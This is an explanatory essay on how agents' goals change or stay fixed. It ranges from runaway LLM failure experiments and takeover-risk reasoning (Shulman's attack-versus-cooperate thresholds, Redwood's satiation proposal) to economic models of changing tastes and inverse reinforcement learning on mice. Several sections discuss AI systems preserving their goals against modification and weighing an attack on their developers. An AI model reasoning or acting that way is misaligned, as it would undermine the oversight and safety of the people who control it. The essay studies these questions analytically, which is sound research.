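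Pihlakas and Kuriakose published annotated examples and the raw logs but no failure rates, so it is hard to say how common the runaways were. Some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that failures begin at different steps and affect different objectives, so averages would hide them. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but a count of failed runs would not have hidden the failures. They also report that a model that has gone wrong usually doesn't recover.

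An agent that was maximising its score would not give up 110,000 points for 325, so the failures do not fit the researchers' comparison to a runaway optimiser. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models had started to copy their own earlier answers. After 75, 80 and 85, the obvious next number is 90. They also suggest that training combines different objectives linearly, which makes neglecting one of them look acceptable. Hiding the record of past answers would help to tell these explanations apart, since the games can be played well without it.

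A February 2026 revision of the paper still covers only these two models, which are now far behind the best, and no one seems to have replicated the results independently. The tests are reasonable evidence that a model can understand a target and still drift away from it over a long task, but weak evidence about what current models would do or about any model's preferences.

### Cheap needs and endless ones

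How much it takes to fill an agent's need matters more to other people than whether the need has a limit. An AI that needs a whole galaxy to be content is no easier to live with than one that always wants more. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they might still reduce the danger by building systems that need few resources to be satisfied. He argued that an AI deciding whether to attack would compare what it gets by cooperating with what it would get if it attacked and won, and if it attacked and lost.

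Suppose losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1. An AI with modest needs might already get 0.99 by cooperating, so it does better by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 99 percent. An AI that has a thousandth of the world's resources, and whose utility is its share of them, should attack if its chance is above 0.1 percent. The two would behave alike if victory were impossible, or if it were certain and had no downside, so Shulman's distinction matters most when victory is possible but uncertain.

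*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this idea to preferences that training produces by accident. For instance, an AI might want a high score on each task. Developers could give it nearly the highest score whenever they don't catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. The post compares such a preference to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but most people will lie or steal if they have no other way to eat. A hungry dog works well for treats while the trainer is watching, but it may ignore the trainer if there is a spilled bag of food around the corner.

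The AI also has to believe the payments will continue. If cooperation is worth 0.99 as long as the developers keep their word, and the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance they will, its threshold for attacking falls from 99 percent to about 89 percent.

Finding out what an AI wants may be harder than paying for it. The post's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards in two trials. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 if it completed the task, and in the other it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences. The author made the donation but doubts that the answers are reliable, since a model might deny a preference it expects people to disapprove of.

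Satisfying the preferences that are easy to satisfy could also backfire. If nine tenths of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and one tenth is a wish for power, giving it the scores leaves the wish for power as its main motivation, although it could still lose the scores if it were caught seeking power. It might also put less effort into its work. The post therefore recommends the method mainly for AIs that largely want to help and could not yet overpower their developers.

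Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, but they are considering much more powerful systems. They argue that even a superintelligence with limited needs might destroy people's surroundings while collecting the first resources it needed, or might regard people as a threat because they could build a rival to it. Redwood Research agrees that granting an AI's easily satisfied wishes would probably not be enough to keep it under control if it were vastly more powerful than humanity.

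## A person who becomes a werewolf: changing goals and fixed goals that describe the change

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) calls an agent a "wrapper-mind" if all its abilities serve one final goal that nothing inside the agent can change. Many arguments about advanced AI assume an agent like this. In an earlier post, the same blogger asked why they do, since people's goals change and people often welcome the change. Someone who grew up eating meat comes to care about animals and stops. A believer who wanted above all to serve God loses her faith and has to find something else to live for. Every devoted mathematician was once a child who had never heard of higher mathematics. Some people have children partly because they expect parenthood to give them values they don't yet have.

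The usual answer is Omohundro's argument that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it. The blogger accepted the argument but pointed out that it doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

### Alice and the full moon

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, replied that goals may be unstable at first and settle down later. He imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf, find a cure or brainwash her other self. The werewolf has the same kind of reason to get rid of human Alice, since each wants its own goals to win permanently. If neither can win, they may do better to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal than to keep undoing each other's work.

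A light switch shows how such a bargain could work. Suppose that on odd dates an agent wants the light to be on for as many days as possible, and on even dates it wants the light to be off for as many days as possible. Each of these two selves scores 1 for every day the light is the way it likes, and loses 0.2 every time either self flips the switch. The light starts on. If each self flips the switch as soon as its turn comes, over ten days each gets five good days and loses 1.8 for the nine flips, for a score of 3.2. If they agree to leave the light on for five days and then off for five, each still gets five good days but loses only 0.2 for the single flip, for a score of 4.8.

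But on day 9 the odd-day self would gain by turning the light back on, so the deal needs a timer that neither self can override. If the odd-day self can lock the switch on day 1, it has no reason to bargain, because it can score 10 by keeping the light on throughout. The agent may therefore end up pursuing whichever goal it had when a lock became available.

Bensinger's argument works best for selves that conflict, alternate and anticipate each other. Few of the human examples meet these conditions. The child had no goal that mathematics would later frustrate. Future parents expect their values to change and have children anyway. The meat-eater is closer to Alice, since her future vegetarian self will deprive her of burgers, but she probably wouldn't pay for a pill that guaranteed she would never come to care about animals.

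In the follow-up post, nostalgebraist argued for refusing such a pill because values, like beliefs, have to be revisable if they are to be about anything. Someone who loves a particular person, or cares about doing right, cares about something in the world that she may have misunderstood, and she would not want to make that misunderstanding permanent. Nostalgebraist also doubted that people have a utility function, even one that changes over time. On this view, people can pursue a goal rationally but do so only some of the time, and no goal permanently outranks the others. One reader proposed keeping the body in good condition as the fixed goal, and another replied that some people starve themselves to death for a cause.

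But an agent can be open to change without being humanlike. Donald Hobson, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, described an AI that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, after which it makes staples. Its goal can change, but nobody could reason with it. He thought nearly all possible agents with changeable goals would be more like this one than like a person who listens to moral arguments.

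### One goal with dates in it

A goal that changes can always be rewritten as one that does not. The online discussion *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* begins with a superintelligent agent that makes cups and knows that on New Year's Eve its final goal will change to making paperclips. One participant replied that the agent could equally well have "the single unchanging goal" of making cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on. The general recipe is

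U(h) = V₁(day 1) + V₂(day 2) + V₃(day 3) + …

where V₁ is the goal the agent has on day 1, V₂ the goal it has on day 2, and so on. The history h includes the dates, so U itself never changes. If an event triggers the change, the history includes that too. Hobson's AI could have had one goal all along, which was to make paperclips before the walrus and staples after it.

Charlie Steiner, another reader of nostalgebraist's post, accepted that changing goals are equivalent to some fixed goal but didn't think it mattered. He wrote that the universe still moves even though it is equivalent to a fixed set of equations.

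The recipe describes what the agent does if each day's work affects only that day, but it can be wrong when the agent can prepare for a later day. Suppose the cup-maker can spend the last week of December either making 100 cups or building a factory that will turn out 1,000 paperclips in January. If it has the single dated goal, and a cup in December counts as much as a paperclip in January, it builds the factory. If it wants only cups until its goal changes at midnight, it makes the 100 cups. It would also dismantle a half-built paperclip factory for materials and cancel the change of goal if it could.

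The participant who suggested the dated goal added that how we describe an agent doesn't affect what it does. That is true of any one agent, but "wants cups, and will later want paperclips" and "has always wanted cups first and paperclips afterwards" describe two different agents, and an observer can tell them apart before midnight.

### Offering a lock

The light switch allows a cleaner test. Suppose an agent has four days and can flip the switch without penalty. If nobody interferes, the light will be on for days 1 and 3 and off for days 2 and 4. On day 1, someone offers the agent a lock that will keep the light on for all four days. The agent's response depends on what it wants at that time.

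| What the agent wants on day 1 | Score it expects without the lock | Score with the lock | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on every day, and it knows it will want the opposite tomorrow | 2 | 4 | Accepts, and would pay up to 2 |
| Light on every day, and it expects to go on wanting this | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| Light on today, with no interest in later days | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
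| Light on on odd days and off on even days | 4 | 2 | Declines unless paid at least 2 |

Only the agent in the last row has the fixed alternating goal. The other three have goals that change overnight, but two of them have no reason to want the lock, because one doesn't foresee the change and the other doesn't care about tomorrow. If each agent is offered a small payment, say 0.1, for accepting the lock, these three accept and the last agent still declines.

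Suppose the agent takes the lock. We can still describe its goal as fixed if we revise the function. The revised function still gives a point for each odd day with the light on and each even day with it off, unless someone offers a lock on day 1. In those histories, it gives a point for every day with the light on. An agent with this fixed goal alternates when left alone and accepts the lock when offered it. As with the robot that only twitches, some function over histories fits whatever the agent does.

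But the revised function needs a new exception for almost every offer. On day 2 the agent accepts a lock that keeps the light *off*. On day 1 it would have paid 1.5 for the first lock, but on day 3 it refuses to pay 1.5 for the same lock, because with two days left the lock would gain the agent only 1. The description with two alternating goals predicts all these answers from the start, while the fixed function matches them only if we add clauses after seeing them.

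So we can use the lock to distinguish a changing goal from a fixed one only if we limit how complicated the fixed goal may be. A sensible rule is to prefer the shorter of two descriptions that predict the same choices. Statistical methods for detecting switching goals in recorded behaviour make a similar trade-off. By this rule, the agent that takes the locks has changing goals, and the curry diner has one fixed goal with a memory. The result depends on which offers someone thinks to make. If nobody offers a lock, the alternating goal is the shorter description, but it may be wrong.

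Two agents can also behave identically but differ in how they would go wrong. One reader of nostalgebraist's post compared a civilisation whose members bargain with one another to a single mind maximising a function that leads to the same result. Physicists can similarly calculate a ball's path step by step with Newton's laws, or all at once by finding the path that minimises a quantity called action. But the reader suspected that a small mistake in writing the single mind's function could destroy everything of value, while a small mistake in the bargainers' characters might still leave a tolerable bargain.

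### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Even "want the light on today and off tomorrow, then start again" is a fixed rule of a kind, so we can't define a changing goal as one that follows no fixed rule. Economists use a more precise test. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) compare how a person ranks possible futures now with how she will rank the same futures later, given what she has consumed in the meantime. If the two rankings differ, her tastes have changed.

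By this definition, the diner's tastes do not change when she tires of curry. On Monday she already prefers soup to curry for Thursday if she has had three curries by then, and on Thursday she still does. The switch agent's tastes do change, because on day 1 it prefers the light to be on during day 2, but on day 2 it prefers the light off.

According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions are usually thinking of people who seem to change their minds, for instance by putting a job off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. The classic treatment, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955), is about people who give less weight to events the further away they are. Such people stick to their plans only if each extra period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, as with compound interest. People who give extra weight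 to the present will plan to start saving next month and then change their minds when next month comes.

Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on changing tastes gives the simple example of a potential addict. She can avoid a drug, try it and stop, or try it and become addicted. At first she most wants to try it and stop, and least wants to become addicted. Once she has tried it, she will prefer to keep taking it.

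A *naive* chooser picks the plan she now likes best and does not foresee that she will abandon it. She tries the drug, intending to stop, and ends up with the outcome she most wanted to avoid. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan among those she will carry out, as Strotz recommended for people who cannot bind themselves, so she does not try the drug. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan she likes best and keeps to it even after her tastes change, so she tries the drug and then stops.

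Each method has a drawback. The naive chooser ends up with an outcome that is disappointing by her own standards. The sophisticated chooser gives up an outcome she prefers, even though nobody is withholding it from her. She would take a single supervised dose if a clinic offered it with no chance of a second, so her choice depends on how the options are arranged as well as on what they are. The resolute chooser does best by her original standards, but she has to act against what she wants at the time. Gustafsson's objection to carrying out such plans applies here, though it did not apply to Machina's mother.

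Strotz also discussed binding oneself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The clinic serves this purpose for the potential addict, as the lock does for the switch agent.

### Jazz as a skill

In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as fixed over time and much the same from one person to the next, like the Rocky Mountains. Their main reason was that an economist who can explain any behaviour by saying "her tastes changed" has little incentive to look for a change in prices, income or skill that might explain it better.

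Stigler and Becker used music as an example. In their account, a person wants to appreciate music, and she values records and concert tickets only as a means to that. She produces the appreciation from her time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds the skill, so an hour of listening produces more appreciation as she goes on.

Suppose an hour of television is always worth 2 to a listener. Her first hour of jazz is worth 1, and each hour she spends on jazz makes the next one worth 0.02 more. After 50 hours, an hour of jazz is worth as much as an hour of television, and after about 100, the total value of her jazz hours matches what she would have got from television. If she has several hundred hours of leisure ahead, she should start on jazz now, although she would enjoy television more tonight. If she has only 80, she should stick to television. Everyone in this example has the same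 utility function, but an observer might conclude that young people have a taste for learning new music and old people do not, or that the listener's taste changed around the fiftieth hour.

The lock test gives the same result for this listener as Stigler and Becker's account. She would refuse a device that made jazz impossible to learn, and she would pay for lessons that saved her some of the first 50 hours. Her earlier and later selves rank the whole course of listening the same way. Phil's piano lessons in *Groundhog Day* also fit this pattern.

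It is harder to see what skill the believer acquires when she loses her faith. One could say that she has built up a stock of doubt that makes prayer less productive, but unless someone can measure this stock separately, it explains her behaviour no better than "her tastes changed" does. Stigler and Becker's complaint about changing tastes applies equally to unmeasured skills that can take whatever value the economist needs. Their approach seems reasonable as advice about where to look first, but as a claim about people it needs evidence that the earlier self would have endorsed the change.

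### A saver whose changing tastes leave no trace

In some cases, a person's tastes change but she still consumes exactly as if they were fixed. Selden and Wei trace the best-known case to work by Pollak in 1968 and by Donaldson and Selden in 1981. It involves logarithmic utility, under which doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility however much she started with.

Take a saver with 12 to spend over three periods, with no interest. In every period she counts the present fully and each later period half as much. In period 1 she maximises

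ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

and in period 2 she maximises

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are what she spends in each period. Because her utility is logarithmic, she divides her money in proportion to the weights, so in period 1 she plans to spend 6, 3 and 3. In period 2 she has 6 left. She now gives period 2 twice the weight of period 3, so she spends 4 and leaves 2 for period 3.

| How she chooses | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
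|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Naive | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sophisticated | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Fixed tastes, with weights 1, ⅔ and ⅓ | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The sophisticated saver knows that she will later split whatever is left two to one. With logarithms, that knowledge lowers the value of her savings by a fixed amount, however much she saves, so it gives her no reason to save more or less. She spends 6, like the naive saver. A third person, whose tastes never change, would make the same choices at every level of wealth and any set of prices if she maximised

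ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

If we replace the logarithms with square roots, the naive and sophisticated savers no longer agree. The naive saver spends 8, 3.2 and 0.8, while the sophisticated one spends about 8.28, 2.98 and 0.74. For savers of this general type, Selden and Wei find that no fixed utility function describes their choices. They find other cases where one exists, including some where past consumption affects present tastes. In one family of cases, first-period spending does not depend on later prices, as with logarithms. Selden and Wei suspect that a fixed function exists exactly when naive and sophisticated choice agree, but they have not proved it.

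When such a function exists, nobody can exploit the saver through ordinary market trades, although people with changing tastes are in general open to money pumps. No record of her spending, however long, can show whether her tastes are changing, but Selden and Wei point out that a record of her investments sometimes can. Suppose that in period 1 she buys bonds to cover her later spending. The naive saver buys bonds that pay 3 in period 2 and 3 in period 3, then sells some of the later ones to spend 4. The saver with fixed tastes buys bonds paying 4 and 2 from the start and never trades again. Both consume the same amounts, but we can tell from their bond purchases what each was planning.

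The sophisticated saver may also buy bonds paying 4 and 2, since she knows she will spend those amounts. Offering her a locked account would distinguish her from the other two savers. In period 1, she should be willing to give up about 0.35 of her 12 for an account that will release exactly 3 in each later period. The saver with fixed tastes would pay nothing for it because she already likes her own plan best, and the naive saver would pay nothing because she thinks she will stick to 6, 3 and 3 without help.

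### Reasons to keep a goal, and reasons to change it

The lock in these examples protects the present goal from a later one, and many writers on AI expect advanced systems to want such protection. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains the standard reasoning. An AI that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is paperclips, so switching looks bad.

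Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. A program that can copy itself may not care which copy survives, provided that some copy has the same goals. But he lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change them:

- Others can see its goals and will deal with it only if it has certain ones. An agent might come to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and let its partners verify this, because nobody would trust it otherwise.
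- Others have preferences about its goals, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent.
- Part of its goal is expensive to store and hardly ever matters, so it deletes that part.

In most of these situations the agent applies the standard reasoning and gets a different answer. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the captor will make 1,000 more paperclips if the maximiser obeys, and there will be no more if it refuses, the maximiser gets more paperclips by changing its goal. Whether it should give in may also depend on its decision theory, because decision theories differ on how an agent should respond when others can predict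 its choices.

A goal about one's own goals is different, since the change is then part of what the agent wants. Bostrom uses such goals to make sense of people who decide to have a child, who may expect to value the child for its own sake although they don't particularly like children now. Perhaps they want to become people who care about someone in that way, or want a life that includes parenthood and accept the new values as part of it. In both cases, a fixed goal accounts for the change. He also notes that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, so what looks like a change may be a discovery. This fits the meat-eater who decides she was wrong about animals. It is a worse fit for one of nostalgebraist's own examples, in which a youthful longing to find the one true ethics later faded. Nostalgebraist was not sure whether to be glad of this and had no satisfying argument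 that the younger self had been mistaken.

### Marian's wall

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) objects to the standard reasoning itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues distinguish this from choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so its defenders can appeal only to the choice of means. The paper argues that dropping a goal never involves failing to take the means to a goal the agent has.

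In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first day she paints but does not press the button. On the second day she does something else, so the wall stays half blue. She does nothing wrong on the second day, because she no longer wants a blue wall. On the first day she still wants one, but the project has not yet failed. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is not irrational at any particular time.

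Critics replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one unless she presses. If she had thrown away her paint on the first evening, everyone would agree that this was irrational then, even though it would not affect the wall until morning. Southan and colleagues accept the point about paint but make an exception when she throws away the goal itself, because she would then have no unachieved goal tomorrow, whereas without the paint she would still have a goal and be unable to achieve it.

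The two sides seem to assume different utility functions over histories. One function gives Marian a score of 1 if the wall ends up blue and 0 if it does not, whatever she wants by then, so pressing the button scores 1 and not pressing scores 0. The other subtracts a point for every goal that fails while she still has it. Pressing and not pressing then both score 0, so she may do either.

The second function has the awkward consequence that a risk of failure gives her a reason to give up the goal. If there is a 10 percent chance that rain will stop her finishing the wall, pressing the button lowers her expected score by 0.1, while not pressing leaves it unchanged. If she also gains a point for every goal she achieves, she should swap the wall for something trivially easy. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result. Agents that judge the future by the utility function they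 will have at the time tend to rewrite that function, while agents that judge it by their present function resist changes to it. In online discussion, Southan denied that the argument relied on maximising either kind of score. The argument is only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and it includes no prediction that agents will do so.

People have wants of both kinds. Someone who plans to eat tomorrow because she will be hungry would not object to losing the hunger. A parent who wants her child to do well would refuse a pill that made her stop caring, even if she knew she wouldn't miss it. The critics are right about wants like the parent's. Most goals that worry writers on AI are supposed to be of this kind, because they concern how the world turns out. Southan replied that a superintelligence might not care about its goals in this way. That is possible, but an agent that didn't care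 whether its goal would be met tomorrow would be a poor long-term planner, and its makers would probably notice.

Southan also agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep theirs. That concedes much of what Bostrom needs, because his thesis is a prediction about what agents are likely to do. Gallow's finding that Sia will often keep her random desires also supports this prediction. But the paper by Southan and colleagues does counter the stronger claim that any agent that lets its goals change must be making a mistake.

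The same ambiguity affects goals that involve satiation. Suppose someone offers the diner a pill that will stop her tiring of curry. With the satiation stock from the *Groundhog Day* section, her best plan for four nights was curry, soup, soup, curry, which was worth 2.55. If she values her enjoyment of each dinner, she should take the pill, because four curries will then be worth 4. If she values sequences of dinners by her present standards, and the pill only makes her order curry every night, she should refuse it, because four curries are worth 2.41 by those standards. Both utility functions are fixed, and she orders the same dinners under either until someone offers her the pill.

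## Households and mice: testing for changing goals in recorded behaviour

Offering someone a lock on a light switch or a savings account can show what she wants for her later self, but records of ordinary behaviour seldom contain such offers. A shopping diary lists prices and purchases, and a camera under a maze records where a mouse went. Economists have used shopping diaries to test whether people's tastes depend on what they consumed before, and neuroscientists have used recordings of mice to look for moments when an animal's goal changed.

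### Smokers in Spain

A *revealed-preference test* searches a record of purchases for contradictions. A household that buys one basket when another would have cost less reveals that it prefers the first, which is why the tea and coffee purchases in the robot section contradicted each other. A household passes if at least one reasonable utility function would have led it to buy exactly what it bought. The economist does not have to choose a specific formula for utility, so a failure cannot be explained by a wrong choice of formula.

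Kubler proved that almost any record passes if a household's tastes may depend on its future without restriction. Habit models are easier to refute, because they add up a score for each period and let only certain past purchases affect it. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, worked out what a record must look like to fit such a model. In his simplest version, the score for a quarter depends on what the household buys in that quarter and on how much tobacco it bought in the quarter before. A household that plans ahead then buys tobacco up to the point where

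price of a pack = its value now + its effect on next quarter's utility

The second term is negative if smoking now makes the household worse off later. Nobody can observe the two terms separately, so a computer searches for values of each that add up to the price in every quarter and could all come from one score function with diminishing returns. For any given discount factor, it can determine whether such values exist.

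Suppose a smoker buys 6 packs in winter, 10 in spring and 12 in summer, although a pack costs 4 in spring and 5 in summer. Other prices stay the same, and there is no interest or discounting. If she has no habit, she has planned badly, because an eleventh pack worth 5 to her in summer was also worth 5 in spring, when it cost only 4. A habit can explain her purchases. A spring pack might be worth 7 when she smokes it but leave her worse off by 3 in summer, for a net value of 4, which equals its price. A summer pack might be worth 9, because she has smoked more by then, but leave her worse off by 4 in autumn, for a net value of 5, which again equals its price.

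Crawford applied the test to the Spanish Continuous Family Expenditure Survey, which followed each household for up to eight quarters. His data cover 1985 to 1997 and include 2,388 households that bought tobacco. He tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between them. He also measured how often each test rejects simulated shoppers who spend at random. The table instead gives the share of these shoppers who pass.

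| What the test allows | Households that pass | Random shoppers who pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes, with each quarter's total spending taken as given | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Fixed tastes, with spending also planned across quarters | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| The same planning, with effects from last quarter's tobacco | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| The same planning, with effects from the last two quarters' tobacco | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
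| The same planning, with effects from last quarter's purchases of everything | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

In a model of habits with two quarters of memory for tobacco and one for everything else, all but three households pass, but random shoppers pass almost as often. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by the difference between the two rates. By that measure, one quarter of tobacco memory explains nothing. Two quarters do best, with a difference of 11.5 points. This is some evidence that past smoking matters, but much weaker evidence than the 91 percent pass rate suggests.

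Short records are part of the problem. A model with two quarters of memory uses the first two quarters as history, which leaves at most six to test, so it can fit most of what a household does. The data are also rough. The quarterly figures come partly from one-week diaries, so a carton bought in that week may look like three months of heavy smoking. Small errors can also change the result. About half of the households that failed the test with one quarter of memory would have passed if their own interest rate had differed from the published one by half a percentage point. Crawford gives no matching figure for random shoppers, so it is hard to say whether this adjustment supports the theory or only makes the test easier to pass.

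### Looking back or looking ahead

If a longer record did show that a smoker's purchases in one quarter are tied to her purchases in the next, she might be responding to what she has already smoked or to what she expects to smoke. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove that models of these two responses fit exactly the same finite records of prices, interest rates and purchases.

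The reason is easiest to see with the diner. Suppose a curry is worth 3 and a soup 2, and two curries in a row cost her 1.5 points. We can subtract the points on the second night, because she had curry the night before. We can also subtract them on the first night, because she knows that she will have curry again tomorrow. Every sequence of dinners has the same total either way. In general, if u scores today's consumption in the light of yesterday's, the matching function for someone who looks ahead is

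v(today, tomorrow) = δ × u(tomorrow, today)

where δ is the discount factor. The two totals can differ only at the ends, and there the periods before and after the record, which nobody observes, take up the difference.

The equivalence fails if the economist knows when the consumer's plan began or ended, or assumes particular shapes for u and v. It also fails if the whole past affects the present through a stock, like the satiation stock in the *Groundhog Day* section. Both models assume that people foresee everything and follow one lifetime plan, so an unexpected chance to reconsider could distinguish them. Suppose the diner plans curry on Monday and soup on Tuesday, for a total of 5 instead of the 4.5 she would get from curry on both days. On Tuesday the waiter unexpectedly lets her choose again, and she counts only what is still to come. If the past affects her, curry is now worth 1.5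 and she keeps the soup. If only the future affects her, the loss from repeating curry would have fallen on Monday, which she no longer counts, so curry is worth 3 and she changes her order.

An unexpected price change would work similarly. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, gives an example in which eating sugar makes people want more of it later. A one-period tax raises the price from 1 to 1.3 and cuts consumption in that period from 2 units to 1.8. In the next period, after the tax has ended, people consume 2.9 units instead of 3. Someone whose tastes did not depend on past consumption would have no reason to eat less after a surprise tax had ended.

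Auer then looked for habits in supermarket scanner data on breakfast cereal, from 2,282 households in two American towns in 2010 and 2011. When each of the 801 cereals counts as a separate good, 92.6 percent of households pass the test of a model without habits, and 99.6 percent pass with habits included. A stricter version treats a cereal as a bundle of 23 features, such as sugar, sodium and brand, and requires its price to equal the total value of those features to the household. Only 52.4 percent of households pass this version without habits, and 54.7 percent pass if sugar and sodium can be habit-forming.

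The last two figures differ by 53 households. No household could pass without habits and fail with them, because the habit model includes the model without habits as a special case. The pass rate is also nearly the same whether sugar alone (54.6 percent) or sodium alone (54.7 percent) is assumed to be habit-forming. When Auer made small random changes to the prices and quantities, the altered records came about as close to consistent behaviour as the real ones. A household with a full cupboard also buys less cereal next time, whether or not its tastes have changed. The study is more useful as a method than as evidence that cereal is habit-forming, and Auer likewise cautions against inferring large sugar or sodium habits from these purchases.

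### Thirsty mice in the dark

A mouse in a maze makes about 2,000 choices an hour, so its record is far richer than a shopping diary. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a maze by a short tunnel and left the mouse alone in darkness for seven hours. The maze branches six times between the entrance and any of its 64 dead ends. The dead ends and the 63 junctions make 127 places, or nodes. At one dead end, a port gave a drop of water when the mouse poked it, then nothing for 90 seconds.

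Ten mice that had gone without water for up to a day all found the water port within about half an hour, and after about ten drinks could usually run straight to it. During the 90-second delay they generally left to explore or go home, though they could have stayed. Ten other mice had plenty of water in their cages and got none in the maze, yet they explored in much the same way.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour of this kind to rewards that would explain it. The usual assumption is that the animal tends to pick actions that lead to more reward but sometimes picks others. If Q is the total future reward it can expect after an action, then

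chance of an action ∝ e^Q

If one action's Q is one point higher than another's, the agent is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. A computer looks for rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Many different rewards can fit the same choices. For example, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*).

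The standard method finds one fixed reward for each place, which suits these mice badly because they keep running to the port and away from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method that gives the animal several hidden goals, each with its own rewards. The chance of switching goals depends on the current goal and on where the animal is. A mouse near the port has probably just had a drink and is likely to do something else next, while one far from the port may be getting thirsty again. SWIRL can also let the rewards depend on the last few places the mouse visited, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A memory of two places already gives 127 × 127 = 16,129.

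*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced this fixed memory with a small neural network. The method, PRISM, processes the record one step at a time, updates a summary of what has happened so far, and estimates how likely each goal is at that step. With three goals, it found one that leads to the water port, one that leads to the entrance, and one with no clear target, which the paper calls exploration. SWIRL had found the same three.

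### How well do three goals fit?

Sheng and colleagues cut the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps. They repeatedly fitted each model to four fifths of the stretches and scored it on the rest. The score is the held-out log-likelihood, the average log of the probability the model assigned to each move the mouse made. PRISM scored −0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 52 percent for a typical move, and SWIRL scored −0.73, or about 48 percent. With only one goal, PRISM scored −0.87.

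| Number of goals in PRISM | Score | Probability of a typical move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

The score is still rising at six goals, so we cannot conclude from it that the mice had three. Sheng and colleagues chose three because drinking and going home are the only clearly marked events in the maze, which leaves one goal for everything else, and because SWIRL's main results also use three. They added a penalty for switching goals quickly to PRISM only in the mouse experiment, and this penalty partly accounts for the long stretches of a single goal.

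The comparison with SWIRL may also overstate PRISM's performance. At each step in the maze, PRISM's network receives both the mouse's position and its current move. If the score uses the network's output from that same step, as the formulas suggest, PRISM can select a goal to fit a move that is already in its input. That would raise its score without improving its predictions, and extra goals would raise the score further.

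PRISM does recover goal switching in a simulated agent that switches goals. The agent starts out heading for one corner of a five-by-five grid, and a hidden frustration counter goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. Its chance of switching to the opposite corner is 15 percent times the count, capped at 90 percent, and the counter returns to zero when it switches. PRISM was not given the counter, but its estimates followed it closely, and it predicted new runs better than four other methods. One of these, in which the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal, came close. A method that assumes a single reward recovered the values for the first corner slightly better than PRISM did (an error of 2.06 against 2.40), but PRISM did better for the second (5.60 against 6.74).

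Because this agent switches by design, the check doesn't show what PRISM would output for an agent that never switches, but another of the experiments offers some evidence. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and it divided them into four phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. They conclude from their experiments that both biological and artificial agents switch between discrete goals. But someone putting a carrot in a pot still wants it there after she closes the gripper. PRISM is good at finding the phases of a task, whether or not the person's final goal changes between them.

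The same doubt applies to the maze. The port is empty for 90 seconds after a drink, so even a mouse that wanted water all night would have a reason to leave it. Mice with plenty of water also explored, so exploring is more than a way to pass the time. But constant wishes to explore and to drink could still produce the alternation if the mouse explored when the port was empty and returned to drink later.

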